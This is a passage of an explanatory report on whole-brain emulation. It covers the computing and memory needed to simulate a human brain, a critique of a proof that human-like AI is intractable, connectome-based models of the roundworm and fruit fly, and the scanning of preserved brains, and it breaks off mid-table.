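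### Why memory and data transfer are the main limits

A processor has to fetch a synapse's current state from memory before updating it. If each state takes 16 bytes, all the brain's synapses together take 2.7 petabytes. A simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps has to read all of that data 10,000 times a second, or 27 billion gigabytes a second.

An H100, a chip AI companies use widely, can perform about 67 trillion ordinary operations a second, so doing the arithmetic at 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s would take about 209,000 of them. But each chip can read only about 3,000 gigabytes a second from its memory, so supplying the data would take about nine million chips. Even if programmers found a way for the chips to reuse nine-tenths of the data without fetching it again, the chips would be idle most of the time, waiting for data.

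This imbalance has been growing for decades. Peak arithmetic speed tripled every two years, while memory speed grew 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips grew 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates amount to increases of about 59,000-fold, 110-fold and 29-fold. Memory capacity has lagged too. El Capitan has about 540 times the 10 terabytes of memory that Japan's Earth Simulator had in 2004, but it does arithmetic more than 42,000 times faster.

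The links between chips matter because a neuron's synapses may be spread across many chips. Every impulse has to reach all of them, and the chips must synchronize 10,000 times for each second of brain activity. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Cremonesi and colleagues, who found that memory speed and delays between chips limited every kind of neuron simulation they studied, from point neurons to neurons with many compartments.

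The quoted speeds of AI clusters can overstate their capacity to simulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that Colossus, an xAI cluster with 100,000 H100 chips, could in theory exceed 10^20 FLOP/s, and they judge that machines of this class could run a human brain in their moderately detailed scenario. But H100s reach that speed only with circuits designed to multiply dense blocks of numbers. These circuits suit language models but are a poor fit for a brain, where each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others. Without them, the same 100,000 chips peak at about 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s at the same precision, just short of the 1.4 × 10^19 needed, and time spent waiting for data would reduce their speed further.

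### Updating synapses only when an impulse arrives

Most of the work of updating every synapse at every time step is unnecessary. A typical neuron in the cortex fires one to five times a second, so in more than 99.9 per cent of steps no impulse reaches a given synapse, and its state decays along a known curve. An event-driven simulation waits until the next impulse arrives, then calculates all the decay since the last one at once.

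An update of this kind takes about 100 operations instead of 8, but it happens about once a second instead of 10,000 times. If r is the firing rate and e the number of operations per impulse, the demand becomes

FLOP/s = N × a / Δt + S × r × e.

At one impulse a second, simulating the synapses takes only 1.7 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Simulating the neurons still takes 3 × 10^17, because the voltages in their compartments change continuously. The total falls from 1.4 × 10^19 to about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s, close to the higher estimate from the mouse.

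Real savings would be smaller because the synapses that an impulse reaches are scattered through memory, and current chips are slow at reading scattered data. In a large, dense network with a high firing rate, keeping track of all the impulses could cancel much of the benefit. Engineers have built chips specifically for event-driven simulation. The largest such system that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, Intel's Hala Point, has 1.15 billion simple neurons and 128 billion synapses, less than a thousandth of the synapses in a human brain.

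### How complex one neuron is

These estimates depend heavily on how much of a neuron's structure matters. Beniaguev, Segev and London investigated this in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They fed many random patterns of impulses to a detailed computer model of a large pyramidal cell from the rat cortex and recorded when it fired. They trained artificial neural networks to predict its firing, to the millisecond, from the same inputs.

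The networks needed five to eight layers to do this accurately. Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, molecules that respond to a neurotransmitter much more strongly when the nearby membrane is already active. They let a branch of the cell amplify inputs that arrive close together. When the researchers removed these receptors from the model, one hidden layer was enough.

This is good evidence that a point neuron misses much of what a pyramidal cell can do, at least if the detailed model is right. It is weaker evidence about how much computing a brain would need, because the number of layers reflects how hard it is for one kind of network to imitate the cell. In *The ELM Neuron* (2023), Spieler and colleagues matched the same cell model with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, while the earlier networks used millions. Zanichelli and colleagues also cite a suggestion that two to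 five compartments often capture the important interactions between a cell's branches and its body.

Emulators could also keep the full detail and use a larger computer. If every human neuron needed 500 compartments instead of five, the neurons alone would require about 3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or 17 times El Capitan's measured speed. Event-driven updating of synapses would not reduce that figure. Such a machine would be very expensive, but far more plausible than one that tracked every protein complex.

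### The largest simulations so far

Two recent simulations show what current hardware can do. In 2025 a team including the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated an entire mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, modeling each neuron as many compartments. Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, used about 14,000 graphics chips to run a network with as many neurons as a human brain, each modeled as a single point.

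| | Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Human-scale network |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 9 million | 86 billion |
| Synapses | 26 billion | 47.8 trillion |
| Neuron model | many compartments | point neurons |
| Time to simulate one second | about 32 seconds | about 2 minutes |

The human-scale network had only about 550 synapses per neuron, roughly a quarter of the real number. Lu and colleagues based its connections on MRI scans, which show bundles of fibres but not individual synapses. They adjusted the model until its overall activity resembled the blood-oxygen signals from a person's brain at rest. Matching those signals is much easier than reproducing the person's behaviour, and many different networks could do it. The mouse simulation had realistic cells, but its builders inferred much of the wiring from statistics because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse.

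So neither simulation emulates a particular brain. They do show that computers can already hold and update networks of roughly the required size, though much more slowly than a living brain does.

### What an emulation would cost to run

With event-driven updating, the number of chips depends mostly on how much memory the synapses need. An emulation that can learn has to store extra data for each synapse, such as a record of recent activity. This brings the total for a human brain to about 3.5 petabytes, even with many of the numbers stored at reduced precision. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation would need about 40,000 of them. If the emulation could leave out the weakest synapses without changing the person's behaviour, 10,000 might be enough, but nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation.

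At about 2 dollars per chip per hour, a rough cloud price in 2026, one emulation would cost 20,000 to 80,000 dollars an hour, or about 175 to 700 million dollars for a year of continuous running. Newer chips would reduce the number of machines needed. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra holds 288 gigabytes, so about 12,000 of them could store the full 3.5 petabytes.

Adding chips would speed up an emulation only to a point. With 20,000 H100s, each chip would handle 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds to calculate one step. Each step can take 100 microseconds at real-time speed but only 20 at five times that speed, which leaves about 9 for exchanging impulses with the other chips. At ten times real time, the limit is 10 microseconds, so the arithmetic alone takes too long. More chips would shorten the arithmetic but not the delay in sending a message between them. An emulation on such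 hardware could think a few times faster than a person, but not thousands of times faster.

These figures would be much higher if emulations needed hundreds of compartments per neuron or detailed chemistry. They also don't include scanning the brain.

### A proof that human-like AI is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) raise a more general objection in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that cognition may be a form of computation, but maintain that nobody can feasibly recreate it in a machine, and offer a mathematical proof that creating systems with human-like cognition is intractable.

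The proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build an AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. She has perfect data and may use any learning method, present or future. Her program can be any size up to a fixed limit and only has to match human behaviour slightly more often than chance. Even then, according to the theorem, no method can reliably succeed in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

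To prove this, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples, each pairing a string of bits with one extra bit. Either some short, efficient program predicts the extra bit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to determine which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had shown that the puzzle is NP-hard, which means a fast solution would yield fast solutions to a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none.

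If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could run it on the puzzle's examples and test the resulting program on fresh ones. The solver would answer "perfect" if the program beat chance and "chance" otherwise. Her method would therefore solve an NP-hard puzzle quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that it cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that Dr Ingenia's method has to learn from human behaviour, but the proof applies it to the puzzle's examples. Those examples could follow almost any pattern that a computer can efficiently generate, so a method might work well on human behaviour and fail on them. The theorem shows that no fast method can learn every such pattern, which computer scientists already knew.

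Guerzhoy illustrates the error by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs. The same proof would then show that no computer can feasibly learn to classify those photographs, although computers have done so since 2012. It would even apply to telling light images from dark ones. Real data have structure that a suitable learning method can exploit. For example, human chess moves nearly always obey the rules of chess.

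Defenders of the proof could reply that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so some of their behaviour must be as hard to learn as the puzzle. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have limited working memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the examples included the written steps, they might be much easier to learn from. He claims only that van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, not that he has shown it to be learnable. His objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands.

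### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026 AI systems overturned another long-standing belief about hard problems. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts. According to the exponential time hypothesis, which Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, which a Claude model discovered. In 2^o(n), the exponent grows more slowly than n.

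This does not affect van Rooij and colleagues' theorem, which depends on NP-hardness and not on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. A method can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. For example, a method that took 2^√n steps for n variables would need 2^100 steps, or about 10^30, for a problem with 10,000 variables. That is far fewer than 2^10,000 but still far too many to carry out. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) also notes that the refutation would not establish that P equals NP, which a polynomial-time method for 3-SAT would prove.

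The refutation does undercut a looser reading of the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues say that scaling up to situations of human complexity must consume an "astronomical" amount of resources. NP-hardness alone doesn't establish how quickly the required resources grow, and researchers can no longer use the Exponential Time Hypothesis to show that they grow exponentially. In practice this makes no difference yet, because no computer could store a formula large enough for OpenAI's algorithm to do anything other than try every possibility. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that such a formula would need at least 2^131071 variables and clauses.

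### Copying a brain instead of learning from its behaviour

Even a repaired version of the theorem would not apply directly to brain emulation. Dr Ingenia sees only what people do and has to search an enormous space of programs for one that does the same. Someone emulating a brain would examine the mechanism that produces the behaviour, which can make the task much easier. For example, someone who can open an encryption machine may be able to read its secret key directly, even if working out the key from encrypted messages is infeasible.

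The theorem is also about finding a suitable program, not running it. Its setup guarantees that a program capable of human-like behaviour exists, and the result holds even if that program is quick to run. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an emulation that runs efficiently once built.

van Rooij and colleagues also reject building a mind piece by piece. They argue that if engineers could feasibly model each part and combine the parts, they would have a feasible way to model the whole, which the theorem forbids. But the theorem only forbids this for someone who has nothing except examples of behaviour. An emulator would combine models of neurons according to a scanned wiring diagram, which Dr Ingenia doesn't have.

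Emulators would still have to infer some things from recordings, such as how strongly each synapse acts and how it changes with experience, because a scan may not reveal them. Models with different settings can produce almost the same activity, so a good fit to the recordings doesn't guarantee that a model is right. But researchers can divide this work into many small problems, such as predicting how one type of cell responds to known inputs, and they can stimulate neurons to get the data they need. The less a scan reveals, the more emulators have to infer from activity and behaviour, and the closer their task comes to Dr Ingenia's.

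## The roundworm and the fruit fly: what a wiring diagram can reproduce

In 1986, biologists published a wiring diagram of the entire nervous system of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Nobody has yet built a validated emulation of the worm. An ordinary home computer can run a model of all 302 neurons, so computing power is not the obstacle. If researchers have not managed to emulate so small a brain in 40 years, the prospects for emulating the 86 billion neurons of a human brain look poor.

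Evidence from the fruit fly seems to suggest the opposite. It has hundreds of times as many neurons as the worm, yet a very crude model based on its wiring correctly predicts which cells make a fly feed or clean itself.

### What the worm's wiring diagram leaves out

A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and through how many synapses. John White and his colleagues took about 15 years to make the roundworm's. They cut worms into thin slices, photographed the slices under an electron microscope, and traced each neuron from one photograph to the next with coloured pens. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the map had about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between nerve and muscle, and 600 gap junctions, which are pores that let current pass directly between cells. It was a composite of five worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten more and found that 40 to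 50 per cent of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

Even a perfect connectome would not be enough to run a simulation. Photographs don't always show whether a synapse excites or inhibits the receiving cell, or how strongly. Knowing which genes a cell uses helps, but it can mislead. One of the worm's temperature-sensing neurons, AFD, has the molecular machinery to inhibit its partner AIY, but it excites AIY by releasing a different chemical.

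The properties of each cell are also missing. Most of the worm's neurons signal with smoothly varying voltages rather than impulses, and these voltages depend on the cell's ion channels. Researchers have made direct electrical recordings of only a few of these channels, so modellers borrow values from other species.

Finally, some signals never pass through a synapse. Neurons release neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with a matching receptor. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 kinds of receptor for them, and biochemists have identified 461 matching pairs. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines such pairings with data on which cells make which molecules into a draft map of this "wireless" network. The network is dense, and several of its main hubs are neurons that biologists had hardly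 studied.

### Measured signals and predicted signals

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well the wiring predicts how neurons affect one another. They engineered worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow more brightly when active. Every 30 seconds they switched on one neuron in the head for up to half a second and recorded the rest. Across 113 worms, they covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

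In 1,310 of the pairs, activating the first neuron reliably changed the activity of the second, by whatever route, under strict statistical criteria. Pairs joined by a direct synapse were more likely to show this effect. But many directly wired pairs reliably showed no response, and some pairs responded strongly although the wiring between them was weak or indirect.

Signals can take many routes through a network, so the team also built a model from the connectome that added up the effects of all the routes. Pairs of neurons with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured responses than other pairs, but the model was poor at predicting how strongly each pair would respond. Its R², a statistic for which 1 is perfect agreement, was below zero, which is worse than guessing the average response every time. Randi and colleagues then let a computer choose the best sign and strength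 for every known connection, without adding new ones. The match improved but was still poor, so wrong guesses about sign and strength could not be the whole explanation.

Neuropeptides explained some of the signals that the wiring did not predict. The researchers repeated the experiment on 18 mutant worms that lack a protein needed to release neuropeptides, and in these worms the wiring predicted the signals somewhat better. The clearest case is a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing synapses, all of them weak. In normal worms it activated three types of neuron that the model predicted would stay silent, and in the mutants those responses shrank or vanished. The team found 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only through neuropeptides, some of them in less than a second, though biologists had usually thought of neuropeptides as slow.

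The experiment has weaknesses. The worms were immobilised, and the genetic changes slowed the strain to at most a fifth of the normal average speed even when free to move. The model also rests on assumptions about timing that may be wrong, although the findings about silent synapses and RID's unexpected partners don't depend on the model. Drifting chemicals may matter less in a larger brain, where they have further to travel, but mammals use neuropeptides too, including in the cortex.

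### Worm models with bodies

Several groups have built worm models anyway, filling the gaps with estimates. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, joined a simulated nervous system to a simulated body that can crawl. As of 2018, signals ran only from neurons to muscles, so the nervous system received no feedback about the body's movements.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, closes that loop. It has 136 neurons with 14 types of ion channel, and each neuron is divided into compartments less than two thousandths of a millimetre long. A body with 96 muscles moves through simulated fluid and sends information back to the neurons. The virtual worm zigzags towards food much as a real one does, and it can no longer move forward properly if the modellers remove its synapses.

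This is the most complete worm model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, but it is a long way from an emulation. It leaves out more than half of the neurons and reproduces one behaviour, while real worms also search, mate, sleep, and learn which smells go with food. The modellers checked only five neurons individually against electrical recordings and assigned values to the others by grouping them with similar cells. They used a computer search to find synapse properties that reproduced recorded brain activity. The model's correlations between neurons then differed from the measured ones by a mean squared error of 0.076, or typically about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. This fit is modest, and it is a weak test of the model because the search was set up to produce such a match.

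Other researchers train artificial neural networks to predict the worm's brain activity from its recent activity, without modeling the underlying biology. Simeon and colleagues did this with recordings from 284 worms, and their networks could predict up to about 20 seconds ahead. They estimated from how quickly errors fell as they added data that predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

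### Different settings, the same activity

Another problem with choosing synapses by searching for a good fit is that many different choices may fit equally well. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a circuit that produces a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, varying the strengths of the synapses and the properties of the cells. Widely different combinations produced almost indistinguishable rhythms.

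Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose neuron A excites C directly and also affects it through B. Each cell's activity is the sum of its inputs, each multiplied by the strength of its connection. If A's activity is 1, B's is the strength of A→B, and C's is the strength of A→C plus the product of the strengths of A→B and B→C.

| | A→C | A→B | B→C | Activity of B | Activity of C | C if B is silenced | C if B→C doubles |
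|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| Version 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Version 3 | 8 | 2 | −1 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

A researcher who recorded all three cells perfectly could not tell these versions apart, because B is always at 2 and C at 6. Knowing that B excites C would rule out only version 3. Silencing B would immediately show which version is correct. So experiments that interfere with neurons, as Randi and colleagues' did, are more useful for emulation than recordings alone.

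The last column is more worrying for a plan that depends on copying a person. If experience doubled the strength of B→C, three copies that had behaved identically in every test would start to behave differently. An emulation could pass every test on the day it was made and still learn the wrong things afterward.

### A fly brain built from synapse counts

*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) presents a model of the fruit fly's brain that uses almost no fitting. The team started from the FlyWire project's connectome of one adult female and used all 127,400 neurons whose tracing people had checked by then. They built the model as follows.

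1. Every neuron is the same point neuron. It rests at −52 millivolts, fires when its voltage reaches −45, and then resets.
2. Each neuron is either excitatory or inhibitory. Software had already predicted from the microscope images which transmitter each cell releases. The team treated two transmitters, GABA and glutamate, as inhibitory and all others as excitatory.
3. The weight of a connection is the number of synapses in it, multiplied by 0.275 millivolts, with a minus sign if the sending cell is inhibitory.
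4. The researchers make chosen sensory neurons fire at random times with a set average rate, and see which other neurons respond.

Between impulses, a neuron's voltage v and its incoming signal g change according to

dv/dt = (g − (v − V_rest)) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

and whenever a connected neuron fires, g jumps by the weight of the connection. An impulse that arrives through 100 synapses raises g by 27.5 millivolts. Because g fades within a few milliseconds while v responds slowly, v rises by only about 4.3 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so one such impulse doesn't make the neuron fire, but two arriving together do.

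The only number the team fitted was 0.275. They set it so that when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, a motor neuron called MN9 fired at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the proboscis, the fly's extendable mouthpart. The other values came from the connectome, the transmitter predictions or earlier research.

### How well the fly model did

The team compared the model with experiments on living flies. They used light to switch particular types of neuron on or off, and watched the proboscis or recorded the activity of other cells.

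| Question | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Which cell types respond to sugar? | 10 of 10 |
| Which of these extend the proboscis when switched on? | 8 of 10 |
| Which of five types does a fly need in order to respond to sugar? | 3 of 5 |
| Which of 11 types does a fly need in order to respond to water? | 9 of 11 |
| Which of 106 types in the feeding region lift the proboscis when switched on? | 101 of 106 |

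Of the model's 164 testable predictions, 91 per cent agreed with the experiments. The large screen of 106 cell types inflates this figure, which Shiu and colleagues report as 84 per cent without the screen. Only 14 of the types lifted the proboscis, so answering "no" every time would have been right 87 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent for the model. But the model did far better than guessing at the most important part of the screen, finding the types that did lift it. It picked out 11, and 10 were correct.

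Two other results are hard to attribute to chance. When the researchers shuffled the connection weights at random, sugar activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, but it did so in every simulation that used the real wiring. The model also made an unexpected prediction about taste cells called Ir94e neurons. Earlier work had suggested that these cells attract flies to salty food, but in the model they suppressed feeding. When the team switched them on in real flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis to weak sugar water.

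The model also worked for a second circuit, the one that makes a fly clean its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive cells connect directly to the same neuron in this circuit, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the neuron, although the wiring diagram alone suggests that both would. Recordings from flies confirmed the prediction.

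The fly model's failures are informative because they involve the kinds of information that the worm's connectome lacks. No neuron in the model fires unless something stimulates it, so inhibiting a quiet cell has no effect. In a real fly, silencing an inhibitory cell can allow other neurons to fire, which is probably why the model got an inhibitory cell type called Phantom wrong. It also failed on Usnea, a cell type that appears to work through neuropeptides. The model's success also depends on knowing whether each connection is excitatory or inhibitory. When the team treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the rate of false alarms in the screen rose from 1 to 16 per cent.

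The fly and worm results are compatible because the two teams asked different questions. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a fly cell would respond at all, in two well-studied circuits that run from a sense organ to a movement. They warn that their model's exact firing rates are unlikely to be right. Randi and colleagues asked how strongly each neuron throughout the worm's head would respond. The worm's wiring was also of some use for the less exact question of which pairs of neurons tend to have large responses.

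### The embodied fly of March 2026

In early March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company whose head of engineering is Philip Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean off dust, and eats. The company said it had "uploaded" a fly, and the video drew millions of views.

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), posted a few days later, is much more restrained. It describes combining existing parts: the 2024 brain model, another group's model of the fly's visual system, and a simulated body with 87 joints. The program goes through a loop every 15 milliseconds.

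1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons. Sugar on a leg activates taste cells, for example, and virtual dust activates touch cells in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads a handful of output neurons. Two control turning, one controls forward speed, and MN9 controls feeding.
4. Separate controllers turn these few signals into movements of the joints, which change what the fly senses next.

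The controllers for walking had already learned to imitate real flies, so the brain model doesn't compute the leg movements. Eon compares the model's output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, and they work in groups. Eon's engineers also chose by hand how strongly each signal affects the body. The company calls the simulated fly's vision "somewhat decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour, and says that learning and internal states such as hunger are largely missing.

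*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a realistic walk proves little about the brain model behind it. The researchers connected a model of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body, assigning signals from 148 sensors in the body to the worm's sensory neurons at random. An artificial neural network then learned, by trial and error, to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's six legs. The simulated body walked very much like a fly, although worms have no legs and the combined model has no biological meaning. Brunton and colleagues argue that a randomly connected network would have worked equally well in place of the worm's neurons, since all the learning took place in the part that drove the legs. They don't report testing one, but the worm result is enough to show that a realistic walk doesn't require a realistic model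 of the fly's brain.

In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga makes the same complaint about Eon's fly and adds that the company hasn't published enough detail to show whether its brain model does better than a random network. The article says Eon used trial-and-error learning to join the parts, whereas Eon describes hand-chosen links and controllers trained by imitation. Either way, the fly could walk convincingly even with a bad brain model. Shiu told the magazine it was fair to say the fly was "not a full blown copy".

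*No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, goes further and argues that a body with built-in routines for walking and grooming can hide a brain model's mistakes by turning even badly timed signals into a neat step. The virtual world may also be so simple that only one action makes sense at each moment. The foundation would instead check whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

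These criticisms are right about the walking. They apply less to the fly's decisions to clean itself or eat, which do depend on signals passing through the brain model. But Shiu and colleagues had already tested those two circuits in 2024, with better controls, so the video is a good illustration that adds very little evidence.

### A complete male fly, and video games

Eon's fly had to rely on trained controllers partly because its model included the brain but not the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The nerve cord sends the legs and wings their detailed instructions. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that researchers studying a combined map of the brain and cord found that local groups of neurons, rather than a central command, control much of walking and flight.

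On 3 September 2026 the journal *Cell* published another such map, in Berg, Beckett and colleagues' *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (2026). It covers the brain and nerve cord of a single male, joined through an intact neck. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), the map contains 166,700 neurons of 11,710 types, and the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, even with AI doing much of the tracing.

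Male and female flies respond very differently to some of the same sights and smells, but just under 5 per cent of the neurons in the male brain are unique to males or differ in form from the female version. About 12 per cent have different wiring. These neurons are concentrated in decision-making regions, so an emulation that was 95 per cent accurate could still behave like a different animal if its errors were in those regions.

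Within days, programmers had connected the male map to video games. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* reports demonstrations with *Doom* and *Super Mario 64*, and others connected it to the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined how the demonstrations worked and concluded that most of those whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome.

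Some programmers had trained a flexible network to read the connectome's activity and choose the moves, as in the digital sphinx. Others had adjusted the connectome's connections until the program played well, so they were no longer simulating the fly's brain. The creator of the *Beat Saber* demonstration said it had overlearned one song and couldn't play others, so it was making little use of its visual input. Mineault is pleased that so many people are playing with real data, and thinks including the nerve cord could greatly improve simulations. But he still considers a working loop through an unaltered connectome a research problem.

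### Missing measurements or missing physics

The long failure to simulate the worm accurately is not yet worrying, because nobody has had the complete data needed for a serious attempt. Researchers first controlled worm neurons with light in 2005, and the first broad atlas of how signals spread appeared in 2023. Zanichelli and colleagues know of no recording that covers 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once, and of no worm simulation that includes neuropeptides. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation of any kind.

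The pattern of errors also suggests that measurements are missing. If some process in the worm were uncomputable, better data should eventually stop helping, but so far it has helped each time. Randi and colleagues predicted the worm's spontaneous brain activity using simple mathematical descriptions of the signals they had measured, all of which a computer can evaluate, and did better than any model based on the wiring. Blocking neuropeptides, which the wiring diagram omits, brought the signals closer to predictions based on the wiring.

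Even the best predictions were imperfect, so something else may still be missing. In 2023, a group led by Gal Haspel proposed systematically stimulating the worm's neurons to measure how each one responds to its inputs, and then simulating the whole animal. If a model built from such measurements still failed, and better measurements didn't help, the case for a deeper obstacle would be much stronger.

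The fly model's success is narrow. In one-second simulations, it reproduced reactions that flies perform without having to learn them. It has no update rules (the rules by which experience alters neurons and synapses), so its connections never change and it can't form a memory. Mineault notes that wiring drives function in flies, whose brains are very similar to one another, whereas learning shapes much of what the mammalian cortex does. People acquire many of their values through experience, so those values are probably closer to what the fly model omits than to what it reproduces.

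Shiu and colleagues also took their wiring from one female and tested their model on other flies, so they didn't copy an individual. This worked because the feeding circuit is much the same in all of them. Nobody has shown that a model can reproduce something one fly learned and another didn't. The emulation-first strategy would need to do this for humans, because its supporters want to copy particular people whose values they trust.

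## What would have to be read from a human brain

To copy a particular person, emulators would need data from that person's own brain, down to individual synapses. Nobody knows how to collect this data from a living person. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong, telling synapses apart requires a resolution of about 15 nanometres. MRI scans of living brains are more than 6,000 times coarser than that. Laser microscopes can resolve details of about a micrometre, but only in the outermost millimetre of tissue. Researchers therefore plan to scan dead brains, using a procedure that destroys them.

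1. *Preserve.* Technicians treat the brain with chemicals that fix its structure in place.
2. *Slice or expand.* They cut it into sections a few tens of nanometres thick, or into larger blocks that they swell with a water-absorbing gel.
3. *Image.* Microscopes photograph every section or block.
4. *Trace.* Software follows each neuron from image to image, and people correct its mistakes.
5. *Assign molecular properties.* Researchers work out what type of cell each neuron is and how its synapses and ion channels behave.
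6. *Run.* Programmers combine the map with rules for how neurons respond and change, and connect the model to a real or simulated body.
7. *Check.* Testers compare what the model does with what the person did.

### Whether a preserved brain still contains its memories

The procedure can work only if a chemically fixed brain still holds what the person knew. There is some reason to think it does. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their long-term memories. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a new memory when given to an animal around the time of training, but they don't affect recall when given six or more days later. Long-term memories therefore seem to depend on stable structures rather than on continuous activity.

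It is less clear which structures those are. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, write that most studies support the usual answer, synapses, but that there is no conclusive proof. One finding that complicates this answer is that the spines on some neurons disappear in the cold and grow back in the same places on rewarming. If memories survive that, something other than the spines must record where the spines were.

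*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of 312 neuroscientists about this. Thirty-three were experts on the physical traces of memory, and the rest had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. Respondents were asked to imagine an animal's brain preserved under ideal conditions, first with fixative chemicals and then by deep cooling.

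| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular details? | 70.5 per cent agreed |
| Could anyone, in principle, read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain? | 45.6 per cent agreed, 32.1 per cent disagreed |
| How likely is it that the preserved brain holds enough information to decode at least some memories? | Median 41 per cent |
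| How likely is it that an emulation could reproduce the animal's memories, using recordings of activity from other animals only? | Median 40 per cent |
| The same, but with recordings from that animal's own brain before its death? | Median 62 per cent |

On the third question, answers clustered around 75 per cent and around 10 per cent, so few people held the middle view that the median suggests. Only 7 per cent of the conference group and 12 per cent of the memory experts replied to the invitation, and some who replied called their own answers wild speculation. Self-rated expertise in memory made no significant difference to the answer.

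The 40 per cent figure is more relevant to a human copy than the 62 per cent figure, because nobody can record the activity of every cell in a human brain. Even 40 per cent may be too high, since it assumes ideal preservation. When people donate their bodies to science, the brain usually goes without blood for a while before it is preserved, and cells and synapses may be lost. The median respondent expected the first human emulation around 2125.

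### Imaging and tracing

The largest piece of human brain yet imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues report that it contains roughly 16,000 identified cells, and that people have fully checked the tracing of 104. A whole brain is about 1.2 million times larger, and its images would take up 2 to 2.8 trillion gigabytes. The best compression methods shrink such data up to 128-fold, which would still leave 16 to 22 billion gigabytes. The finished map would need only a few million gigabytes, because it would list neurons and synapses instead of storing pictures of them.

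The two main ways to take the pictures are electron microscopy and expansion microscopy. Electron microscopes can show synapses directly but need extremely thin sections. Expansion microscopy swells the tissue to around 20 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can show details that would otherwise be too small. The LessWrong memo compares how long each method would take in microscope-years (one microscope running for a year).

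| | Electron microscopy | Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | Expansion microscopy with faster optics |
|---|---|---|---|
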